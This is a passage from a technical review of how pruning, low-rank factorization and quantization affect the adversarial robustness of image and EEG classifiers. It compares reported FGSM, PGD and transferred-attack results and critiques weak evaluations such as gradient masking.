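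Barsbey and colleagues' theory, like that of Guo and colleagues, rests on Lipschitz constants, but the two reach different conclusions because they treat the total weight differently. Guo and colleagues remove weights without replacing them, so the total falls, while Barsbey and colleagues keep the total fixed and concentrate it in fewer places. Pruning and retraining a network can both reduce the total and concentrate what remains. When Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole filters towards zero and also shrinks the total weight, robustness rose slightly at very low penalties and then fell as the penalty increased.

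Most of the experiments compare unpruned networks that differ in how much they could be pruned. The table shows two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Both were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned with increasing penalties on whole units. The attack is AutoPGD, one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack, with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255.

| Penalty | ViT, CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, CIFAR-10, AutoPGD | Swin, SVHN, clean | Swin, SVHN, AutoPGD |
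|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin network lost 30 points of attacked accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues found the same trend for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, the Square Attack and full AutoAttack, so the trend does not depend on one attack or on the attacker having usable gradients.

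A penalty might damage a network in other ways, so they also tested the mechanism more directly. If compressible networks have a few sensitive directions that every image shares, a single perturbation should fool the network on many images. In fully connected networks, stronger concentration increased vulnerability to such universal perturbations. Scaling up all the weights made the networks easier to attack one image at a time, but did not make them more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

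They also tracked attacks on a one-layer network with a few dominant directions. PGD converged to one of those directions within six steps, while a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs took about 200 steps to find them.

### Why the studies disagree

Attack strength explains part of the conflict. A vision transformer that Barsbey and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy of 11.1% under AutoPGD at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. At 8/255, compression has no robustness left to reduce, and an FGSM gain of a few points on an ordinarily trained network probably reflects failed attacks. Barsbey and colleagues therefore used 2/255 for ordinarily trained networks. Jordao and Pedrini measured the gains in the table above at 8/255, but they report that pruning also helped ResNet56 at other FGSM budgets.

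More recent evidence for pruning also comes from small attack budgets. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed 80% of individual weights from networks that classify images in several visual styles. At a maximum-norm budget of 2/255, FGSM accuracy on images from the training styles rose from 80.5% to 88.4% on the PACS dataset and from 57.0% to 62.4% on OfficeHome. The paper also tested PGD and concludes that sparse networks are substantially more robust. However, its pruning method includes a penalty meant to help networks generalise to unfamiliar styles, so sparsity may not be the only cause of the gains.

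Robustness also depends on what is removed. Guo and colleagues and *Domain-Aware Pruning* removed individual weights, which should help against maximum-norm attacks according to the bound of Barsbey and colleagues. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on individual weights offset some of the harm from concentrating weight in a few units. This fits the favourable results for unstructured pruning. However, *Structured Bayesian Compression for Deep Neural Networks Based on The Turbo-VBI Approach* (2023) compared pruned LeNets on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and found that structured methods gave more robustness to FGSM than unstructured ones. All the networks lost accuracy rapidly without adversarial fine-tuning, and the test included no stronger attack.

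Jordao and Pedrini's gains also came from structured pruning, so they conflict more directly with the 2025 theory. But removing a tenth of the filters may not concentrate the remaining weight very much. Barsbey and colleagues saw a slight initial rise in robustness in two residual networks and none in VGG16, and Jordao and Pedrini found a similar split between ResNet56 and VGG16. The match may be a coincidence, because Jordao and Pedrini removed filters, while Barsbey and colleagues only penalised them.

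Fine-tuning can reduce robustness further. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on attacked CIFAR-10 images, pruned its filters layer by layer, and fine-tuned it. As they removed more filters, its robustness fell much faster than its clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images could explain this by undoing the earlier training on attacked images, but the pattern persisted when they fine-tuned on attacked images as well, which suggests that pruning contributed. An ordinarily trained network has much less robustness to lose, so the result does not show that fine-tuning would damage it in the same way.

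### Moderate and destructive pruning

An engineer cannot judge from the compression rate alone whether pruning is moderate. Merkle and colleagues used nine methods to prune a ResNet-18 for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the network's clean accuracy for four of these methods.

| Method | Unpruned | 75% removed | 94% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights, whole network | 85.57% | 86.58% | 86.01% | 82.36% |
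| Random weights | 84.96% | 86.85% | 86.20% | 48.79% |
| Smallest filters, whole network | 85.37% | 83.96% | 66.62% | 37.92% |
| Random filters | 86.31% | 86.02% | 80.35% | 61.51% |

At a compression rate of about 94%, removing the smallest weights left clean accuracy intact, while removing the smallest filters lowered it by almost 19 points. Random filter pruning did better than magnitude filter pruning at the two highest rates, so a ranking that seems sensible can itself reduce accuracy. Comparing structured and unstructured pruning at the same rate may therefore mean comparing a network that has lost much of its clean accuracy with one that has not.

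Merkle and colleagues tested four architectures with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, making 3,048 measurements. They found "sweet spots" where a pruned network kept or improved its robustness. For each network, they chose attack budgets ranging from one too weak to affect the unpruned version to one that fooled it on more than half the images. Their results therefore show that pruning can preserve an ordinary network's limited robustness to small perturbations, and they state that pruning is not a defence. They also criticise Guo and colleagues for relying on one budget and one pruning method.

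*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) offers a reason for the turning point. Removing weights limits how far a layer's matrix can stretch a perturbation. But extreme sparsity also sharply raises the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. The layer then responds strongly to a few directions and hardly at all to others, an effect that is left out of bounds based only on the largest stretch.

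*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) shows a similar gap between guarantees and performance in networks that control simulated robots. Under its theorem, pruning steadily improves certified robustness, a guaranteed limit on the harm an attacker can do. But on a one-legged hopping robot, measured robustness rose only until about 40% of the weights were removed, then fell as the robot's ordinary performance declined.

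The usual measures of robustness stop being useful once clean accuracy collapses, because worst-case accuracy must fall too. Barsbey and colleagues divide attacked accuracy by clean accuracy to allow for differences in clean accuracy, but this does not solve the problem. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has 10% accuracy with or without an attack, so it gets a perfect ratio of 1.

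Pruning can reduce robustness before it reduces clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues studied sparse activations instead of sparse weights, training LeNet-300-100 with a penalty that switched off more of the units feeding its last layer. As the share of inactive units rose from 45% to 76%, FGSM accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 rose from 28.6% to 39.9%, but it fell to 21.0% when 95% of the units were inactive. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points throughout. According to *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review of this research, Wang and colleagues also saw robustness drop before clean accuracy as they pruned more. An engineer who stops pruning only when clean accuracy begins to fall may already have removed too much.

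## Low-rank factorization: replacing large weight matrices with small ones

Low-rank factorization removes whole directions from a layer, whereas pruning removes weights or filters. A factorized layer responds to its input only along a small number of directions, so an attack that changes the input only in the other directions has no effect. Even so, networks trained in factorized form often have lower FGSM accuracy than the originals, and the main recent methods try to recover the lost accuracy.

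### Three small matrices and their singular values

An n × m weight matrix W of rank r is equal to a product of three smaller matrices:

W = U S Vᵀ

U is n × r, V is m × r, and S is r × r. In both U and V, the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The layer uses Vᵀ to reduce its m inputs to r numbers, S to mix those numbers, and U to expand the result to n outputs.

The three factors hold r(n + m + r) weights instead of nm. In the earlier example of a 512 × 512 matrix at rank 32, S adds 1,024 weights to the two thin matrices, which lowers the compression rate from 87.5% to 87.1%. At any rank above 212, the factors would hold more weights than the original matrix. Narrow layers reach this limit at lower ranks, so factorization works best on wide ones.

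Multiplying by U preserves a vector's length, and so does multiplying by Vᵀ if the vector lies in the span of V's columns. All the stretching therefore comes from S. Its singular values, which are also the nonzero singular values of W, are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one.

Suppose a layer has singular values of 2 and 0.5, so κ is 4. If an image produces an input of length 1 along the weak direction, the output has length 0.5. An attacker then adds a perturbation of length 0.1 along the strong direction, which changes the output by 0.2. The attack changes the input by 10% and the output by 40%.

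### A bound on relative change

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, extended this reasoning to a whole network f:

(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ÷ (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖) ≤ product of all κ(W) × product of all κ(σ)

The left side is the relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. The right side is the product of the condition numbers of the weight matrices W and of the activation functions σ.

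For a single matrix, the bound assumes that the layer multiplies the size of the change by at most its largest singular value, and the size of the clean input by at least its smallest nonzero one. The second assumption is guaranteed only if the input has no component in the directions the layer discards. For example, a layer that keeps the first of two inputs and drops the second has a single nonzero singular value, 1, so κ is 1. If the input is (0.1, 1) and the attacker adds 0.1 to the first value, the input changes by about 10%. The bound then limits the output change to about 10%, but the output doubles. The bound can therefore fail for the low-rank layers that factorization produces.

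Even where the condition-number bound holds, it doesn't bound accuracy, because whether a label changes depends on the gap between the two highest scores, which the condition number doesn't measure. A relative change of 0.5% in the output can swap the top two classes when their scores are 10 and 9.9, but it takes a change of about 71% when the scores are 10 and 0.

The bound is also very loose. If all 16 layers of VGG16 had a condition number of 1.97, the product would be about 52,000, and a 1% change in the input could in principle change the output by a factor of 520. The condition number is better treated as something to control during training, in the hope that this improves attacked accuracy.

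### Why low-rank training makes layers less stable

Cutting a trained matrix down to a lower rank does not raise its condition number, κ. If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, keeping the two largest lowers κ from 8 to 2. But the condition number can rise when a network trains in factorized form from the start. Savostianova and colleagues trained full and low-rank versions of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The condition numbers grew moderately in the full network but sharply in the low-rank ones, which had a compression rate of 80%. The researchers suggest that the few remaining singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters.

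*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, by Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, reports a milder case in VGG16. In one layer, ordinary training gave singular values from 0.94 to 1.86, a condition number of 1.97. Plain dynamical low-rank training (DLRT), which trains the factors directly, gave 64 singular values from 0.82 to 2.78, a condition number of 3.38. The paper attributes a fall in FGSM accuracy from 54.96% to 43.39% on UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs, to this higher condition number. One layer is weak evidence for that, and the paper notes that the difference may be smaller in other layers and architectures.

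### How RobustDLRT works

The paper's remedy, RobustDLRT, adds a penalty to DLRT. Each training iteration has three stages.

The first is basis augmentation. U and V restrict the layer to r input and r output directions, which may not be the best ones. RobustDLRT computes the gradient of the loss with respect to U and V, appends these gradients as extra columns, and makes all the columns perpendicular again. This doubles the rank to 2r. A new 2r × 2r matrix Ŝ initially represents the same layer, but training can then use the added directions.

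The second stage keeps the enlarged U and V fixed and updates the coefficients Ŝ with several gradient steps (ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments) on the ordinary loss plus β times the penalty.

In the last stage, truncation, the algorithm computes the singular values of Ŝ and discards the smallest ones, as long as the square root of the sum of their squares stays below a threshold, which is a fixed share of the norm of Ŝ. For example, with singular values of 3, 2, 0.2 and 0.1 and a share of 0.1, the threshold is 0.36. The last two values, combined in this way, give 0.22, so the algorithm discards them and the rank returns to 2. The algorithm thus sets the rank of each layer separately during training.

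The penalty is

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖, with α² = ‖S‖²/r

where α² is the average of the squared singular values. If the singular values are 3 and 1, their squares are 9 and 1, the average is 5 and the penalty is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66. It is zero only when all the singular values are equal, which makes κ equal to 1. The penalty in Defensive Quantization pulled every singular value towards 1, but this one leaves the layer's overall scale free and only discourages differences.

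Schotthöfer and colleagues prove that κ ≤ exp(R/(√2·ς²)), where ς is the smallest singular value. In the example, this bound is 54.6, but κ is 3. An intermediate inequality in their proof gives a tighter bound, κ ≤ √(1 + √2·R/ς²), which is exactly 3 in the example. Either bound is useful only if ς is not too small, and truncation helps by removing small singular values.

The penalty acts on S alone, so it controls W only if the columns of U and V stay perpendicular. LoRA, a method better known for fine-tuning large models, trains its factors together by ordinary gradient descent and does not keep their columns perpendicular. On UCM at ε = 0.1, VGG16 had 78.68% FGSM accuracy with RobustDLRT and 73.81% with LoRA plus the penalty. Adding the penalty to LoRA also lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points. The extra computation is small, lengthening an ImageNet epoch from 26 minutes 7 seconds to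 27 minutes 51 seconds, or by 6.6% (the paper gives about 3%).

### White-box results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives averages over ten training runs. "Low-rank" means DLRT without the penalty, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | Training | Compression rate | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 89.82% | 76.22% | 34.97% |
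| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Low-rank | 94.37% | 89.23% | 74.07% | 28.74% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | RobustDLRT | 94.18% | 89.49% | 76.04% | 32.77% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 95.42% | 79.94% | 32.09% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Low-rank | 73.42% | 95.39% | 79.50% | 30.32% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | RobustDLRT | 75.21% | 94.66% | 82.03% | 38.05% |
| ViT, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0% | 74.37% | 43.58% | 16.03% |
| ViT, ImageNet | Low-rank | 58.02% | 72.27% | 42.70% | 15.47% |
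| ViT, ImageNet | RobustDLRT | 57.98% | 72.25% | 43.17% | 25.24% |

At ε = 0.3, plain low-rank training lowered VGG16's FGSM accuracy by 6.2 points, and the penalty recovered about two thirds of that loss. Both transformers ended up with higher FGSM accuracy than their uncompressed versions. Their figures are not comparable with VGG16's because the transformers were given CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, and the attack changed the enlarged images. The experiments did not include CIFAR-100.

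The same method did worse with a transformer on UCM. At ε = 0.3, accuracy was 89.71% for the uncompressed network, 62.45% for the plain low-rank network and 69.94% for RobustDLRT. The penalty recovered just over a quarter of the 27-point loss.

The attack needs some care. The paper calls it ℓ2-FGSM, but it doesn't fix the Euclidean length of the change. It divides the gradient g by its largest absolute entry:

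x′ = x + ε · g / max|gᵢ|

This version changes one pixel value by the full ε and the others by less. Suppose the gradient is (0.8, 0.2, −0.1) and ε is 0.3. Standard FGSM changes all three values by 0.3, for a linearised gain of 0.33. This version changes them by 0.3, 0.075 and −0.0375, for a gain of about 0.26. It is therefore weaker than standard FGSM under the same maximum-norm limit, and in an image with thousands of pixel values, most may hardly change.

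The CIFAR-10 pipeline divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the attack acts on the scaled values, an ε of 0.3 lets a pixel value change by about 19/255, which is still a large budget, more than twice the usual 8/255. The difference between 34.97% and 28.74% may therefore only reflect how often a weak single-step attack fails.

The paper also tests two five-step attacks. Under one of them, Jitter, at a budget of 0.045, VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.54% uncompressed, 66.21% after plain low-rank training and 69.93% with RobustDLRT, much the same pattern as under FGSM.

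The results for the second attack, Mixup, were much more striking. At a budget of 0.75, the uncompressed VGG16 had 16.12% accuracy and RobustDLRT had 81.26%. But with the same penalty strength, one FGSM step at 0.3 cut RobustDLRT's accuracy to 32.77%. An attacker allowed 0.75 could use those FGSM images, so the 81.26% must be due to the Mixup attack failing. This is the first warning sign that Athalye and colleagues list.

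The choice of β also favours RobustDLRT slightly, because the paper reports the best-performing β for each network and attack, whereas an engineer must choose one value before knowing the attack.

A test in an appendix helps separate the effect of the penalty from that of compression. On UCM at ε = 0.3, adding the penalty to the full-size VGG16 raised its FGSM accuracy from 54.96% to 68.01%, with 92.51% clean accuracy. Adding it to the compressed version raised FGSM accuracy from 43.39% to 53.30%. Compression therefore lowered FGSM accuracy both with and without the penalty. Factorization instead reduces the computation the penalty needs, from the order of n³ operations for a full matrix to r³ for S.

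### CondLR and the choice of baseline

Savostianova and colleagues had already tried to control the condition number with CondLR, which clamps the singular values instead of penalising differences between them. After each update, CondLR computes s, the root mean square of the singular values, and moves any value outside the interval from s − e to s + e to the nearest end. Here e = τs/(2 + τ), where τ is a tolerance chosen by the engineer. This keeps the condition number at or below 1 + τ. For example, if the singular values are 3, 2 and 1 and τ = 0.5, then s is 2.16 and the interval runs from 1.73 to 2.59. The 3 becomes 2.59 and the 1 becomes 1.73, so the condition number falls from 3 to 1.5. Unlike RobustDLRT, CondLR needs the rank of each layer in advance.

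Schotthöfer and colleagues compared the two methods, along with LoRA and SVD pruning, on CIFAR-10 with VGG16. SVD pruning uses a penalty during training to encourage low rank. The paper calls its attack ℓ1-FGSM, but the attack uses the sign of the gradient, so it is essentially standard FGSM with a maximum-norm budget. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.006 is about 1.5/255.

| Method | Compression rate | Clean | FGSM, 0.002 | FGSM, 0.006 |
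|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 89.83% | 78.61% | 53.71% |
| Low-rank, no penalty | 94.58% | 89.55% | 74.71% | 47.56% |
| RobustDLRT | 94.35% | 89.35% | 78.72% | 54.15% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 89.97% | 72.25% | 50.17% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 80% | 89.33% | 68.23% | 36.66% |
| LoRA | 50% | 89.97% | 67.71% | 38.49% |
| LoRA | 80% | 88.10% | 64.24% | 29.90% |
| SVD pruning | 50% | 89.92% | 67.30% | 36.98% |
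| SVD pruning | 80% | 87.99% | 63.57% | 29.27% |

RobustDLRT has the highest FGSM accuracy in the table and far fewer weights than its rivals. However, Schotthöfer and colleagues took the last six rows from the CondLR experiments, where the networks were trained differently, so those rows are not directly comparable with the others. Savostianova and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained VGG16 had 90.87% clean accuracy and 46.40% under FGSM at 0.006, more than 7 points below the uncompressed network in the table. Schotthöfer and colleagues started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference.

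Comparing each method with its own baseline is fairer. RobustDLRT gained 0.4 points at 94% compression. CondLR's best setting at 50% compression, τ = 0.1, gained 5.7 points, reaching 52.12% accuracy. At 80% compression, its best setting lost 4.0 points. RobustDLRT still looks better at high compression, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

Savostianova and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the condition number as an explanation. All the networks below are VGG16s tested on CIFAR-10 against FGSM attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 0.006.

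| Training | Compression rate | Limit on κ | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | None | 46.40% |
| Cayley SGD | 0% | 1 | 45.08% |
| Projected SGD | 0% | 1 | 41.24% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 1 | 41.57% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 1.1 | 52.12% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 48.77% |

Cayley SGD and Projected SGD keep every full-size weight matrix perfectly conditioned (κ = 1), yet both gave lower FGSM accuracy than ordinary training. In the compressed networks, requiring κ = 1 also did worse than allowing it to be slightly higher. A low condition number is therefore not enough to make a network robust. Controlling κ seems to help low-rank training, but the singular values also need some room to differ.

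Schotthöfer and colleagues repeated their comparison with PGD in an appendix. It is unclear from the FGSM results alone whether the penalty makes harmful input changes rarer or only harder to find in one step. Factorization adds no rounding that would mask gradients, but the penalty could still change the curvature of the loss.

### Earlier tests with PGD

Two earlier studies tested low-rank structure with PGD, although neither trained factorized networks as its main method. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, made the activations low-rank but did not constrain the weights. During training, they attached an extra layer with a low-rank matrix and penalised the network when that layer failed to reproduce the activations. This pushed the activations for the whole dataset towards a small set of shared directions. A second penalty stopped the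 network from reducing the first by shrinking its activations to almost nothing. The extra layer is not used at test time, so the network is no smaller, but its activations compress well.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a maximum-norm budget. The transferred attacks were generated on the ordinary network. The low-rank penalty applies just before the final layer.

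| Network | 8/255, white-box | 8/255, transferred | 20/255, white-box | 20/255, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 31.0% | – | 4.5% | – |
| ResNet-50, low-rank activations | 78.5% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 26.7% | – | 2.3% | – |
| ResNet-18, low-rank activations | 31.3% | 60.8% | 15.7% | 23.6% |

The gain of more than 47 points for ResNet-50 at 8/255 comes mostly from gradient masking. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 20/255 barely strengthened the white-box attack, while the transferred attack reduced accuracy to 20.6%. Sanyal and colleagues included transferred attacks because they suspected that low-rank structure might mask gradients, but they still presented the white-box figures as evidence of robustness.

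ResNet-18 showed no such reversal, and its gain at 8/255 was much smaller, at 4.6 points. Adding a second low-rank penalty earlier in the network raised the gain to 10.9 points. Even these figures are doubtful, because the attack had not converged. The ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 40.9% under 7 attack steps to 26.7% under 20, and more steps would probably have lowered it further. Gomes's ordinary ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy under 25 steps at the same perturbation size.

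On CIFAR-100, Sanyal and colleagues used the 20 coarse labels. At a perturbation size of 8/255, low-rank activations raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 29.9% to 38.7% for ResNet-50 and from 23.2% to 25.4% for ResNet-18. At 16/255 and above, transferred attacks again lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy more than white-box attacks did.

In the version of their experiment closest to weight factorization, Sanyal and colleagues replaced the training penalty with an explicit low-rank layer. This was less successful than the penalty, leaving the network about as easy to attack as the ordinary one, and sometimes easier. They suggest that a bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training, before the layer has learned which directions matter.

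*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) begins with a linear classifier whose inputs occupy only some of the available directions. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the classifier gives them weights of 1.5 and −0.5, so that its score equals their shared value. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would produce the same score on every clean image, but they reduce the sum of absolute weights from 2 to 1, which halves the largest shift a maximum-norm attack can cause. Projecting the weights onto the directions that the data occupy makes this change. Langenberg and colleagues proved that the projection cannot reduce robustness if it leaves the weights at least as sparse by their measure.

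They then trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, and attacked both with FGSM and 20-step PGD at a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). After ordinary training, the attacks changed the predicted label of nearly every image the networks had classified correctly. Adversarial training greatly reduced that share and also made some of the weight matrices sparser and closer to low-rank.

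To test whether low-rank weights cause robustness or are only a side effect of adversarial training, Langenberg and colleagues replaced adversarial training with penalties on the sum of absolute weights and on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In the convolutional network, they held the first penalty fixed and raised the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer. Attacks succeeded less often as that penalty grew, but still more often than against adversarially trained networks. Clean accuracy was 90.41% with ordinary training, 86.40% with PGD training and 83.99% with the strongest nuclear-norm penalty.

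Langenberg and colleagues' nuclear-norm penalty tends to drive small singular values to zero, so that a few dominate, while the penalty in Schotthöfer and colleagues' RobustDLRT pushes the remaining singular values towards being equal. Both may still help, because the nuclear-norm penalty also shrinks the sum of the singular values, which reduces how much the layer can amplify any change in its input. The same distinction applied in the theories of pruning, where removing weight reduced sensitivity but concentrating a fixed amount of weight increased it. Sanyal and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50 is consistent with this. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, limiting only the largest singular value of each layer raised accuracy from 31.0% to 43.8%, while a method that also reduced a measure of rank reached 37.6%.

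## Attacks computed on the uncompressed network

Some studies compute the attack on the uncompressed network and then test the compressed network on the altered images. Accuracy is usually higher in this test than in white-box tests like those of the low-rank networks, where the attacker used the compressed network's own gradients. This can make compression look protective when it isn't.

### An attacker who holds only the public network

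Companies often compress a public network and install it in a product. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to attack such a product. Someone who buys the device and extracts the compressed network can attack it directly. Someone who can't extract it can download the public original and compute the attack on that. An attacker may also use the compressed network in a consumer security camera to attack the hidden full-size version, and through it the firm's other products.

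Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PubDef* that attacks from public networks deserve the most attention, because they take little skill and a company can limit other attacks by keeping its weights secret and watching for suspicious queries. They add that their own defence is unsuitable when a company ships the weights to users, who can reverse-engineer the software. This seriously limits its use for compressed networks, since engineers usually compress a network to run it on users' devices.

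The test is realistic when the compressed network stays on a server or in hardware that is hard to read, and the attacker cannot collect enough of its predictions to train a substitute. Huckelberry and colleagues trained such a substitute using the predictions of an 8-bit network.

### Why borrowed gradients do less damage

Let h be the compressed network's gradient and g the uncompressed network's. A direct FGSM attack raises the compressed network's linearised loss by ε·Σ|hᵢ|. An attack computed on the uncompressed network changes each pixel value by ε·sign(gᵢ) instead, so the gain is

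ε · Σ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

Each entry adds to this sum if its sign is the same in both gradients and subtracts from it if the signs differ. Suppose h is (0.5, 0.3, −0.1, 0.1). The direct gain is 1.0ε. The transferred gain is 0.8ε if only the third entry's sign differs, and zero if only the first entry's does.

On the linearised loss, a transferred attack can never beat a direct one, so almost any difference between the networks makes the target look more robust. The difference may come from compression, but it may also come from longer training or a different random starting point. Mądry and colleagues' uncompressed CIFAR-10 network was about 11 points more accurate under FGSM at 8/255 when a separately trained copy supplied the gradients. (On the true loss a transferred attack sometimes does more damage than a direct one, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.)

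### One low-rank network, two attacks

*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* gives results for both kinds of attack on UCM, the set of aerial photographs. The table shows accuracy under the paper's ℓ2-FGSM at ε = 0.1. The compressed networks have about 95% fewer parameters than the uncompressed ones.

| Network | Attacked with its own gradients | Attacked with the uncompressed network's gradients |
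|---|---|---|
| VGG16, uncompressed | 76.40% | – |
| VGG16, low-rank | 72.41% | 91.81% |
| VGG16, RobustDLRT | 78.68% | 92.47% |
| VGG11, uncompressed | 78.66% | – |
| VGG11, low-rank | 67.55% | 91.81% |
| VGG11, RobustDLRT | 72.96% | 92.66% |

The plain low-rank VGG16 is 4 points less accurate than the uncompressed network when each faces an attack computed on itself. It appears to be 15 points more accurate when both face the attack computed on the uncompressed network, but that attack uses the wrong gradients for the low-rank network. RobustDLRT, which adds a penalty to low-rank training, improves only slightly on plain low-rank training under this transferred attack, and the penalty strength differed between the two tests.

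Rehman and Shafique define a useful measure for such cases, called transfer efficiency:

(clean accuracy − transferred accuracy) / (clean accuracy − direct accuracy)

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the transferred attack lowers accuracy as much as the direct one. The low-rank VGG16 has 93.92% clean accuracy. The transferred attack lowered this by 2.1 points and the direct attack by 21.5, giving a transfer efficiency of about 0.10.

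The paper attributes the high accuracy to low-rank training, which it says moves the weights far enough from the baseline to be an effective defence. However, the low-rank network and the network used to compute the attack were trained separately on UCM from the same ImageNet weights, so one was not a compressed copy of the other. A second full-size VGG16 trained the same way might also have resisted the attack, but the paper does not include one.

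Larger budgets widen the gap between the two tests. The low-rank VGG16 had 88.09% accuracy under the transferred attack at ε = 0.25 and 76.00% at ε = 1. The direct attack reduced its accuracy to 43.39% at ε = 0.3, so its worst-case accuracy at ε = 1 can't be higher than that.

### Pruned and quantized copies

Attacks transfer much better when the compressed network inherits its weights from the network used to compute the attack. Zhao and colleagues pruned and quantized two trained networks, LeNet5 for MNIST and CifarNet for CIFAR-10 (85.93% clean accuracy), and then fine-tuned them. They used DeepFool and iterative versions of FGSM and its ℓ2 counterpart, and reported trends rather than a table of accuracies. The iterative FGSM attack took 12 steps with ε = 0.02, but it is unclear from the paper whether ε limits each step or the total change.

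Attacks computed on the full networks also worked on moderately pruned ones, and vice versa. Transfer from the full network was weakest near the sparsity where clean accuracy was about to fall, though Zhao and colleagues call the benefit marginal. Attacks computed on extremely sparse networks no longer worked on the full network, but those networks had also lost much of their clean accuracy.

Quantizing both weights and activations made little difference above 8 bits. At 4 bits, attacks became slightly less effective in both directions, except for the iterative ℓ2 attack on LeNet5. One reason is that such coarse rounding also prunes small weights. The 4-bit format has three bits after the binary point, so its levels are 0.125 apart and a weight of 0.05 becomes zero. The 8-bit format has six bits after the point, so the same weight becomes about 0.047.

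Zhao and colleagues mainly credit the 4-bit format's smaller range, which clips large weights and activations. Their formats changed both the range and the spacing between representable values, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The direction of transfer can matter more for quantized networks than for pruned ones. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested universal perturbations with a budget of ε = 10 on CIFAR-10. Perturbations computed on the full-precision network caused error rates of at least 67% in quantized networks, while those computed on quantized networks had limited success against full-precision and pruned ones. Gradient masking may explain the difference, because attacks computed from misleading gradients also work poorly against other networks.

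Rehman and Shafique's *AERIAL* study (2026) separates direct and transferred attacks most clearly, although its data are EEG brain recordings, not images. Removing half of EEGNet's weights barely changed its accuracy under direct PGD but weakened transferred attacks. The table gives the transfer efficiency for EEGNet and a second network at a maximum-norm budget of 0.005 on standardized signals.

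| Network and compression | Original to compressed | Compressed to original |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, half the weights removed | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit after training | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| ShallowConvNet, half the weights removed | 0.897 | 0.904 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit after training | 0.979 | 0.996 |

Pruning slightly weakened transfer for all nine people in the dataset, in both directions and on both networks. For attacks from the original EEGNet on the pruned one, an efficiency of 0.963 corresponds to about 1.3 points of accuracy.

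The gradients followed the same pattern. Pruning left the sign of EEGNet's gradient unchanged on 86.1% of entries, compared with 98.6% for 8-bit rounding. If all entries were equally large, 86.1% agreement would mean that a transferred FGSM attack raised the loss 72% as much as a direct one. The transfer efficiency was much higher, which suggests that the gradients disagreed mainly on small entries, although PGD also takes many steps and accuracy does not fall in proportion to the loss.

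Among the nine people, those with better gradient alignment did not consistently show better transfer, so Rehman and Shafique do not claim that alignment caused the difference.

Their figures also make low-rank compression a less convincing explanation for the VGG16 result. Removing half of a network's weights reduced transfer efficiency by about a tenth at most, while the separately trained low-rank VGG16 had an efficiency of only 0.10. This comparison is rough because the data, attacks and compression rates differ. Zhao and colleagues also found that separate training can limit transfer without compression. They trained pairs of uncompressed networks from different random starting weights, and only 7% of DeepFool's altered images transferred between the two LeNet5 networks, compared with 60% between the two CifarNets.

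### Attacks too strong to compare networks

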